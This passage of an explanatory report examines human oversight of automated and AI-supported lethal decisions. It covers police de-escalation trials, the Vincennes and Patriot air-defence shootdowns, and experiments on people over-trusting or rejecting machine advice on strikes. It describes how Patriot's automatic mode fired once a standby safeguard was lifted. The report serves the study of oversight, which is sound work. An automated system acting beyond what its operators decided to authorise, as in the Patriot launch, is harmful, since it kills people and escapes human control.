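| 3 metres | 0.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 5 metres | 1.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 metres | 2.0 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

These figures are rough, because an attacker starting from rest takes longer and a wounded one may keep running. But each extra metre gives the officer about a fifth of a second. In the shooter task, roughly that much extra time cut the share of unarmed men whom Denver officers shot from 15% to 4%. In the simplified model of accumulating evidence, more time has a similar effect. If the player waits until the score is 8 points from the start instead of 5, the average number of glances rises from 19 to 37 and the error rate falls from 12% to 4%.

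Distance gains almost no time against a gun, since a pistol bullet crosses ten metres in about three-hundredths of a second. It makes the officer harder to hit, but cover does so more reliably. An officer behind the engine of a car can let a suspect make the first move and will probably survive if waiting was a mistake. Cover therefore raises the amount of evidence the officer should require before shooting. Suppose half the people in such encounters are armed. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off, β*, is 0.5. If cover makes a miss only half as bad as a false alarm, β* rises to 2, so the officer should wait for evidence four times as strong. Cover may also make waiting easier because the officer has less to fear.

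A pistol held at eye level can block the officer's view of the suspect's hands and waist. Heusler and Sutter cite a simulator experiment in which officers who held the muzzle lower were less likely to shoot an unarmed suspect by mistake and lost little time.

In an experiment, 15 experienced Dutch officers were less anxious, had longer to aim and shot more accurately when they stepped out of the line of fire before shooting than when they fired first. But stepping first also made them more likely to be hit. Officers therefore need to find distance or cover before an attack starts, rather than waiting until then to gain time.

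Detecting an aircraft at longer range gives a radar crew more time, much as stepping behind a car does for an officer. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second takes 40 seconds to cover ten kilometres, so a crew that detects it ten kilometres further away has 40 more seconds to identify it.

### De-escalation in Louisville and Indianapolis

Police trainers teach this slower approach as de-escalation. The Police Executive Research Forum, a police research organisation, developed one of the best-known American courses, ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics). It is mainly for dealing with people in crisis who do not have a gun, because distance gives officers the most time in those encounters. Arnold Ventures' *They Fought Smarter Not Harder* quotes an advocate who describes the tools as keeping a distance, speaking in a low tone and calming the person down instead of shouting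 orders.

Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2020) evaluated the course in Louisville, Kentucky, in *Examining the impact of integrating communications, assessment, and tactics (ICAT) de-escalation training*. Until then, most evaluations of de-escalation training had used weak designs, and many had studied nurses instead of police. Engel told the Police Executive Research Forum that trained and untrained officers often work together, so assigning officers individually would blur the comparison. The researchers therefore used a stepped-wedge design. They randomly chose which of the city's nine patrol divisions would train first and compared trained divisions with those still waiting, until the whole force had taken the course. The data ran from January 2018 to April 2020, according to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*.

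Incidents of force fell by 28%, injuries to citizens by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. Officers who arrest fewer people have fewer occasions to use force, but these reductions were larger than the change in arrests over the same period, according to the NCJA, an American criminal justice association.

The design has two weaknesses. With only nine divisions, one unusual division can affect the result. The months after training also differ from the months before it in ways other than the training, and researchers can adjust for citywide changes only while some divisions are still untrained. The last weeks of data fell in the first lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic, when police were meeting fewer people.

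Results from a second city make the finding more convincing. *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025) covers a shorter, eight-hour version of the training, with 1,563 officers in six Indianapolis districts and the same stepped design. The number of people on whom officers used force fell by 19.6%, and the number injured in those encounters fell by 25.2%, again by more than a drop in arrests could explain. Officer injuries did not rise significantly, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than Louisville's 36% fall. Many of the improvements in officers' attitudes faded, and supervisors did little to reinforce the training.

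ICAT combines several tactics, so neither trial can separate the effect of officers keeping their distance from that of gentler speech. Officers may also have used less force because they knew their department now disapproved of it.

### Looking for another explanation

*A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) reports a test in Chicago of Situational Decision-making, or Sit-D, a course that teaches officers to question their first impression. It does not tell them to slow down. The course takes 16 hours, split into four sessions that are usually several weeks apart. Officers learn to notice when they are angry or alarmed, and to recognise habits such as assuming the worst or sticking to an early judgment after the situation has changed. In one exercise they describe a scene as a camera would record it, without inferring disrespect or ill intent. They also go through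 about 12 simulator scenarios, roughly 60% of them threatening, and after each one trainers ask how else they could have explained what they saw.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,059 of 2,070 officers to Sit-D, while the rest took other police courses. They compared what the two groups did over the next four months.

| Outcome | Untrained officers | Difference among trained officers | Change |
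|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal force, per 1,000 officers a month | 38 | −8.9 | −23% |
| Discretionary arrests, per 1,000 officers a month | 37 | −8.5 | −23% |
| Days off through injury, per officer a month | 1.2 | −0.57 | nearly −50% |

Discretionary arrests are for offences such as disobeying an officer or disorderly conduct, where an irritated officer could have settled the matter another way. Total arrests of Black people fell by 11%, with no clear change for anyone else, although the course hardly mentioned race. Trained officers made as many traffic stops and recovered as many guns as other officers, so they had not simply become less active.

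This is the strongest evidence on police training described here, because the trial was large, individually randomised and based mostly on outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. However, they had not planned to examine injuries, which also fell. Another weakness is that officers write the reports of force themselves, but the department counts each incident against every officer involved, so a trained officer could not easily shift an incident onto a colleague's record.

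The effects weakened with time. Over a year, trained officers used non-lethal force 12% less than untrained officers and made 18% fewer discretionary arrests. The reduction in injuries began to fade after about five months. Dube and colleagues think officers would need refresher sessions during the year, which fits the Toronto results.

Tests about four months after the course suggest that it helped officers use the available time better. Officers looked at photographs of ambiguous scenes, some for only three seconds, and decided whether someone was committing a crime. Trained officers spent no longer looking than untrained officers and then chose faster, yet they remembered more of the evidence against the answer they chose. In a video where a man fires a gun, drops it and raises his hands, they lowered their estimate of the threat by more than untrained officers did.

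Someone checking a machine's proposed attack needs much the same skill, because the machine supplies a first impression and the overseer has to notice what contradicts it. But the officers trained in the Chicago trial were questioning their own impressions. Doubting a machine that is nearly always right may be harder, and the trial did not test that.

### From less force to fewer wrongful shootings

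None of the three city trials shows that training prevents wrongful shootings. The 2,070 officers in the Chicago trial had only 20 incidents of lethal force in the year after training. If the course had cut lethal force by 23%, as it did non-lethal force, we would expect about eleven incidents among untrained officers and nine among trained ones, a difference that could easily be chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting such a reduction, a trial would need about 460 incidents, which would take a group that size roughly 23 years to accumulate. Even then, the count would include justified shootings as well as mistaken ones.

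Force can also fall without errors falling, because officers who raised their response criterion would use less force against everyone, including people who were dangerous. If officers were missing more real threats, more of them should have been injured. Officer injuries fell in Chicago and Louisville and did not rise significantly in Indianapolis, so the reduction in force probably did not come from ignoring real threats. This is only a rough check, because Chicago's figures include officers who crashed their cars or hurt a shoulder forcing a door.

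The simulator tests in Chicago resemble the decision to shoot more closely. Trained officers fired more often at people who posed a direct and deadly threat, but no more often at people who did not. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity improved. However, the course had given them extra practice in the same kind of simulator, and no one fired at them during the tests.

Some wrongful shootings follow a build-up that an officer could have slowed. The Cleveland officer who shot Tamir Rice might have seen a child with a toy if his patrol car had stopped further away. De-escalation training could plausibly prevent errors like that, though no trial has been large enough to show it. It helps less when an officer turns a corner and sees a hand move towards a waistband. The most relevant trial for that situation is the Dutch one in which three weeks of practice did not change the effect of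 threat.

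## Two air-defence accidents: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

Crews that defend ships and bases against air attack usually see an approaching aircraft only as a symbol on a screen. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The human check failed in opposite ways. The *Vincennes* crew came to hold false beliefs about the airliner's flight although their equipment had recorded it correctly, while the Patriot crews believed their system's false reports of enemy missiles.

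### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

The *Vincennes* was in the Gulf to help protect shipping during the Iran–Iraq war. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the American frigate *Stark* by mistake, and American commanders then received revised rules stressing that they need not wait to be shot at. Shortly before the accident, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airport. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend.

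The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the morning of 3 July from the *Vincennes*'s data tapes and the crew's testimony. Iranian gunboats fired at the ship's helicopter, and at 06:43 GMT the *Vincennes* and another American ship opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, on a course towards the ships.

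| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Events on the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | not given | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a military signal and a possible F-14; a gun jams |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The captain's air-defence adviser tells the regional commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; another officer says it may be an airliner |
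| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, a petty officer reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launches two missiles, which hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

The captain, Will Rogers, had less than the seven minutes in the table because he was directing the fight with the gunboats. Estimates of how long he knew about the aircraft before deciding to fire range from three minutes and 40 seconds to just under five minutes. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the investigation, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. After the gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles. Rogers and his crew faced fear, time pressure and a heavy workload all at once, so it is impossible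 to tell from this accident which did the most harm.

### What Aegis displayed and what it left to the crew

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis, the ship's combat system, as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. A crew member first labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy", and another later tagged it as an F-14 on the main display. Some later accounts overstate what Aegis did. Kahn and colleagues write that it correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this under stress, which the official record does not support. They use the case to illustrate the harm that algorithm aversion can do.

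Aegis accurately measured an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a type of code that airliners use. These data were consistent with an airliner but did not prove that it was one, because military aircraft can send the same type of code and Iranian ones sometimes followed civilian routes. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The crew therefore failed to use correct data, rather than rejecting correct advice, because Aegis gave them no advice.

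The four large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude from a small console display, remember it and compare it with a later reading.

The false identification also had a technical cause. Aircraft carry transponders that answer an electronic query, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Military aircraft use a code type called Mode II, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 sent only Mode III, but on a separate readout the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s.

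That readout showed replies from only one chosen distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as the aircraft approached. The supervisor left it set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so he probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis's own record of the airliner never contained the code. Another operator queried the airliner again and got only Mode III, but by then the report of an F-14 had spread through the room.

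*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents as evidence that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. The missing altitude and the listening point that stayed behind are good examples of such flaws, but they can't be the whole explanation. Several consoles in the room showed the right altitude, and the crew's successive radio warnings to the aircraft gave it as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet.

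### Fitting evidence to an expected attack

The petty officer who reported the descent was the tactical information coordinator, whose job included relaying information about aircraft to the senior officers. In the last minute he repeatedly announced over an internal circuit that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, although his own console would have shown it climbing. He feared that the gunboats had made the officers forget the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

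Rogers's air-defence adviser passed these reports on as fact without checking the display in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached this conclusion independently, so their belief may have come from one man's mistake.

Fogarty asked two Navy medical specialists, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, to explain why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. They suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The crew knew about the warnings for the holiday weekend and the F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and they were already fighting Iranian boats when an aircraft took off towards them. The stray signal then seemed to identify it as a fighter. Once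 the coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, he may have rejected or altered data that did not fit.

Expecting an attack was reasonable, but treating weak evidence as strong confirmation was a mistake. Rogers and Crowe both counted the aircraft's failure to answer warnings as a sign of hostility. But the investigators thought the airliner's pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. If an attacker would ignore such warnings 95% of the time and a busy airline crew 80% of the time, silence would be only about 1.2 times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner, which should barely change anyone's mind.

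Scenario fulfillment is a plausible explanation, but the investigators could not establish it. Fogarty also thought that the crew might have mistaken the coordinator's reports of the falling distance for altitude, or that the coordinator might have misread one number for the other. Several crew members remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. According to the tapes, the only time it was at that height near the ship was 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Some of them may have remembered what they saw after the explosion as happening before it.

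Crowe at first repeated the same errors in public, announcing that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Whether the misread altitude decided the matter

Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew, but they disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. He gave the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for not checking the report, but the letter was later withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe thought neither the F-14 label nor the reported descent was likely to have changed the outcome. He argued that without the label, the crew would still have assumed the unidentified aircraft was hostile, and that it could have attacked from 13,000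 feet as well as from a lower height.

If Crowe was right, the main cause was a very low response criterion. He wrote that Rogers had every right to link the aircraft to the gunboats "until proved otherwise". A crew following this rule in the same position would shoot down any airliner that flew towards them from Bandar Abbas without answering, however well they read their displays, so a clearer display of altitude would not have saved Flight 655. It might have done so if Crist was right that the crew's loss of sensitivity mattered more.

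The timing partly supports Crist's view. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers had already heard it identified as an F-14, but he held fire, partly because his crew had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. He decided to shoot 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. However, the aircraft was also coming within range to attack the ship and would soon be too close for his missiles to be effective, so he might have fired then even without a report of a descent.

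Rogers gained roughly a minute and a half by waiting while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about 10. That would have been ample time for someone to compare two altitude readings, but the delay did not help because nobody used it to check the information behind the decision.

Rogers's staffing had weakened that check. He had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him as an adviser, which left a less experienced officer coordinating the air-defence team. The adviser also had to report by radio on the air and surface fights. The investigators thought the petty officer had taken the lead because he considered the new coordinator weak.

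### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended research into how stress affects the crews of complex warships. The government also promised to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy then set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS.

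Its researchers first watched experienced officers handle simulated missions with the existing displays. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that the officers confused the numbers that identified aircraft, and sometimes remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Some also kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. The crew of the *Vincennes* had made much the same mistakes, but nobody in the simulator was in danger, so time pressure, workload and ordinary limits of memory can produce such errors without fear.

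The programme designed a new display for captains and their tactical action officers. It plotted each aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so an officer could quickly see what the aircraft had been doing. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions someone would have to make to accept it. A later version added an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

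Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the new display on eight expert teams. Each team handled two scenarios with it and two without it, in a varied order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many aircraft, little time and ambiguous information. The experimenters paused the scenarios to ask the teams which aircraft mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five other experts. With the new display, teams named more of the critical aircraft early and midway through a scenario, but not near the end, when the danger may have been obvious. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They exchanged less routine information by voice, which suggests they could see more of what they needed for themselves.

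This is encouraging evidence on real threats, but the *Vincennes*'s error was a false alarm, and the published results do not include how often the teams attacked harmless aircraft. The teams may have taken more action against genuine threats because they had become better at recognising them, or simply because they were readier to act. The new display did not change how many aircraft the teams warned or targeted with radar, which is some evidence against a general readiness to act. The officers rated the evidence panel highly as a way to avoid shooting friendly or neutral aircraft, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a count of mistakes.

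The Navy's researchers also tested training, which in one experiment significantly improved teams' performance in simulated combat, while the level of stress had no conclusive effect. Stress could still do harm in battle, where a crew's lives are at risk. In the programme's first seven years, the researchers found separate benefits from training and from better displays, and they then began to test the two together.

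### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches missiles to intercept them. It can run with a human in the loop (semi-automatic mode) or on the loop (automatic mode). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where it was much easier to misidentify a target.

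On 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Tornado's flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The army had based those criteria on missiles from around the world, and the British inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

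The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Patriot crew had very little independent information. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Every coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

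As on the *Vincennes*, the crew took silence as a sign of hostility. Patriot had already classified the aircraft as a missile, partly because it received no IFF reply. When the crew sent their own query and heard nothing, they may have taken this as separate confirmation, but both missing replies were due to the same broken transponder.

After this accident, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

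The commanders had tried to add a safeguard, but the batteries were in automatic mode and needed no further permission to fire once it was lifted. The director either did not know this or forgot it in the rush. His order removed the only barrier to a launch, although he had not decided to attack anything. An army board recommended a reprimand because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crew had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

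### Trust, training and vigilance

US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry partly blamed those procedures and the crew's training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not the specific threats from Iraq or the signs of a false alarm.

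The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached a similar conclusion. Patriot's operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days in Iraq they had only nine ballistic missiles to engage, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions. The board also criticised the encrypted IFF system, which was already known from exercises to perform poorly, and the weak links between air-defence units.

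Trusting the system was a mistake even though it seldom failed. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 missions is one in about 20,000. But Patriot fired at only nine real missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A crew that thought about all the aircraft it had tracked without incident would conclude that the system was almost never wrong, but an error was far more likely when a symbol for an incoming missile appeared.

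General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay alert for hours while nothing happens and then quickly work out why a machine is wrong. Operators who do less by hand know less about the current situation when they have to step in. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

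Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, after Patriot's first use in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. There were already anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the army then reduced its crews' training and experience. They trained largely through rote drills, which prepared them for standard cases but not ambiguous ones.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley's main complaint is that people supervise automation badly, so more control would help only if operators also had better information and the skill to use it. After 2003 the army added false alarms to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow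 the script. He did not want to abandon automatic mode, since a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot.

### The cases that accident reports leave out

Both Patriot shootdowns count against the catch rate, because the machine was wrong and nobody corrected it. The *Vincennes* is harder to classify. Strictly, the shot was a false alarm by the crew rather than the reversal of a machine's decision, because Aegis had no rule that a climbing aircraft sending only a civilian code was not a threat. If it had contained such a rule, Rogers's order would have been a wrongful override.

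We cannot calculate either rate from accidents alone. We know of two false alerts in Iraq that led to a launch, but to calculate a catch rate we would also need the number of false alerts that crews stopped. The table shows three hypothetical cases.

| False alerts that crews stopped | False alerts that led to a launch | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 18 | 2 | 90% |

An investigator who looked only at the two shootdowns could not tell whether the crews had not improved on the machine's decisions at all (top row) or had prevented 18 wrongful launches (bottom row).

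The wrongful override rate is a little easier to judge, because Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Their recorded rate is therefore zero. But with only nine cases, a true rate as high as 28% would still produce no wrongful overrides about one time in 20. A crew that never overrode the machine would also have a rate of zero.

The Department of Defense's investigation contains some evidence that crews judged well. In the month before Flight 655, American ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in one week that July, so the ships evidently recognised most airliners without challenging them. But one of the mistakes nearly caused a collision in June, when a British Airways flight obeyed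 an American ship's instruction to turn and came close to hitting another airliner.

On 3 July, the *Vincennes* challenged an Iranian military patrol aircraft at 06:48. The aircraft's crew answered that they were on a search mission and would stay away, and the Americans did not fire. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, tracked Flight 655 and decided it was no threat. He considered its path, the absence of radar signals from a fighter, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and earlier experience. Some of his crew thought it was an airliner. Comparing the two captains is useful but not quite fair to Rogers, since the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

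These accidents are also a biased sample because all three were false alarms. Waiting for more evidence can be dangerous too, as commanders stressed after the attack on the *Stark*, but a reader of these cases might conclude that air-defence crews should always demand more. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission. Iraq fired no more of them, so the new rule was never tested against a real attack.

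## Experiments in which people review AI advice

Nobody can calculate what share of false alerts Patriot crews caught in Iraq, because nobody counted the ones they stopped. Experimenters avoid this problem because they decide when the machine's advice will be wrong and record every answer. In a drone simulation published in 2024, people usually gave in to a robot whose advice was random. In experiments published in July 2026, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from a program than from human officers. These results seem to conflict, partly because the two teams counted different things.

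### Measuring automation bias and algorithm aversion

Accepting wrong advice is usually called over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance, as in Raees and Papangelis's *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls the rejection of wrong advice a corrective override and the rejection of right advice a detrimental override. When a question has only two possible answers, the rate of corrective overrides is the catch rate, and the rate of detrimental overrides is the wrongful override rate.

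Someone who gives the same wrong answer as the machine may have reached it alone, so many experimenters ask for an answer before they show the advice, and then let the person change it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) judges whether people relied on the AI appropriately only in cases where their first answer differed from its advice. Other researchers calculate reliance over a different set of cases, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose someone judges 200 pictures, each with two possible answers, and the advice is wrong for 100 of them. The person's first answer is right for 70 of those 100, but they then switch to the machine's wrong answer on 14. Those 14 switches are 20% of the 70 cases where the first answer differed from the wrong advice, 14% of the 100 cases with wrong advice, and 7% of all 200 pictures.

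| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the machine, out of all wrong advice | (30 + 14)/100 | 44% |
| Switches to the wrong answer, out of all right first answers | 14/70 | 20% |
| Switches to the wrong answer, out of all wrong advice | 14/100 | 14% |
| Switches to the wrong answer, out of all advice | 14/200 | 7% |

All four figures describe the same behaviour, and researchers have used each kind of count to measure undue reliance on AI. The figure in the top row matters most for oversight, because subtracting it from 100% gives the catch rate, here 56%. The other rows are closer to measuring automation bias in the strict sense, since they count only people who had the right answer and gave it up.

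Algorithm aversion is harder to measure. A person who rejects correct advice may distrust machines or may be confident in their own answer. To separate these explanations, researchers have to give some people the same advice from a human. Even then, people who prefer the human may believe the algorithm is less able, or they may dislike choosing algorithms, a distinction Antoniou (2025) makes in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*. If the algorithm is in fact less able, preferring the human on that basis is good judgment.

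Experiments on automation bias also need to compare machine advisers with human ones. People defer to human advisers too, so an experiment with only a machine adviser can show that people defer too much, but not that they do so because the adviser is a machine.

### Random advice about firing a missile

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the best-known earlier findings. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight grey images of possible destinations for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each image showing whether it contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen while the participant tried to remember which symbol it had carried. Before the task, the researchers reminded everyone that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children.

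Participants judged the target and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, although they did not know its responses were random. They judged the target again and chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times and never learned which answers were right. When the robot introduced itself, it had said that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs.

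| Measure | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First judgments that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgments reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Judgments that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about the missile that went against the first judgment when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Time pressure does not explain these reversals. The images appeared only briefly, but participants could take as long as they liked to decide, and they had already committed to an answer. Both the unlimited time and the earlier commitment should have made it easier to resist bad advice.

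The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. In the second, which took place online, people reversed their judgments in 68% of disagreements with a humanoid robot, 69% with a talking machine without a human shape, and 65% with a machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

Judging by the averages from the first experiment, when the robot disagreed, people gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were wrong. Those who stood by their first judgment had been more confident in it (66 out of 100) than those who reversed it (49). The figures from the second experiment are less consistent. Taken at face value, they imply that people gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, but the researchers' statistical model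 showed the opposite, so the drop to 41.3% deserves some caution.

Across all rounds of the first experiment, including those where the robot agreed with the person, about 63% of final judgments were right. The robot alone would have been right half the time, so human review improved on it. But the same people would have been right 72% of the time if they had ignored the robot. They corrected about 34% of the robot's errors and wrongly overrode about 9% of its correct judgments. At those rates, human review would improve on a machine that is right half the time, but not on one that is right 90% of the time.

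Participants' main mistake was to assume that an untested machine was good at the task. In the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, and its errors had been unrelated to theirs, it would have been right in about 78% of the disagreements in the first experiment, so reversing their decisions would have been sensible. The experiment is good evidence that people trust machines without asking for proof. No human adviser took part, so it doesn't show whether they would have trusted a confident stranger less.

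People were also more likely to defer to the robot when this meant changing their judgment of a target from enemy to civilian, and so holding fire, than when it meant changing their judgment from civilian to enemy.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Later work with military participants found much less deference. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university, taken from a 2022 survey in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

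After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a team member then offered an identification, and the person could keep or change their own. The team member was an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice would be right.

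The paper gives two sets of switching rates. In the summary statistics, civilians changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice and cadets in 14%, counting both kinds of adviser and both right and wrong advice. The text gives rates about half as high, 11.6% and 6.5%, without a stated denominator, which cannot also be all rounds with advice. In both sets, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians, so that comparison is safer to use than either set of rates.

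Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of 516 rounds and civilians in 9.0% of 1,592. But these totals are about what one would expect for all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians when only rounds with wrong advice were counted, after adjustment for practice scores, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

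The same way of counting creates a bigger problem for algorithm aversion, which the paper puts at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. People whose first answer was right had no reason to switch when the AI agreed with them, yet they seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. Since about half of the advice was right, the measure would be close to 50% for any group that rarely changed its answers. These figures therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

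Neither the cadets nor the civilians clearly treated the AI differently from the human analyst, and this comparison is a better test of aversion. On the lower scale used in the text, cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. They responded more to the description of the adviser, switching in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to civilians of the same age.

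Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is reasonable, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so cadets who relied on it gained nothing. An army that tells its operators that a system has passed its tests may get the same response, including in situations the tests did not cover.

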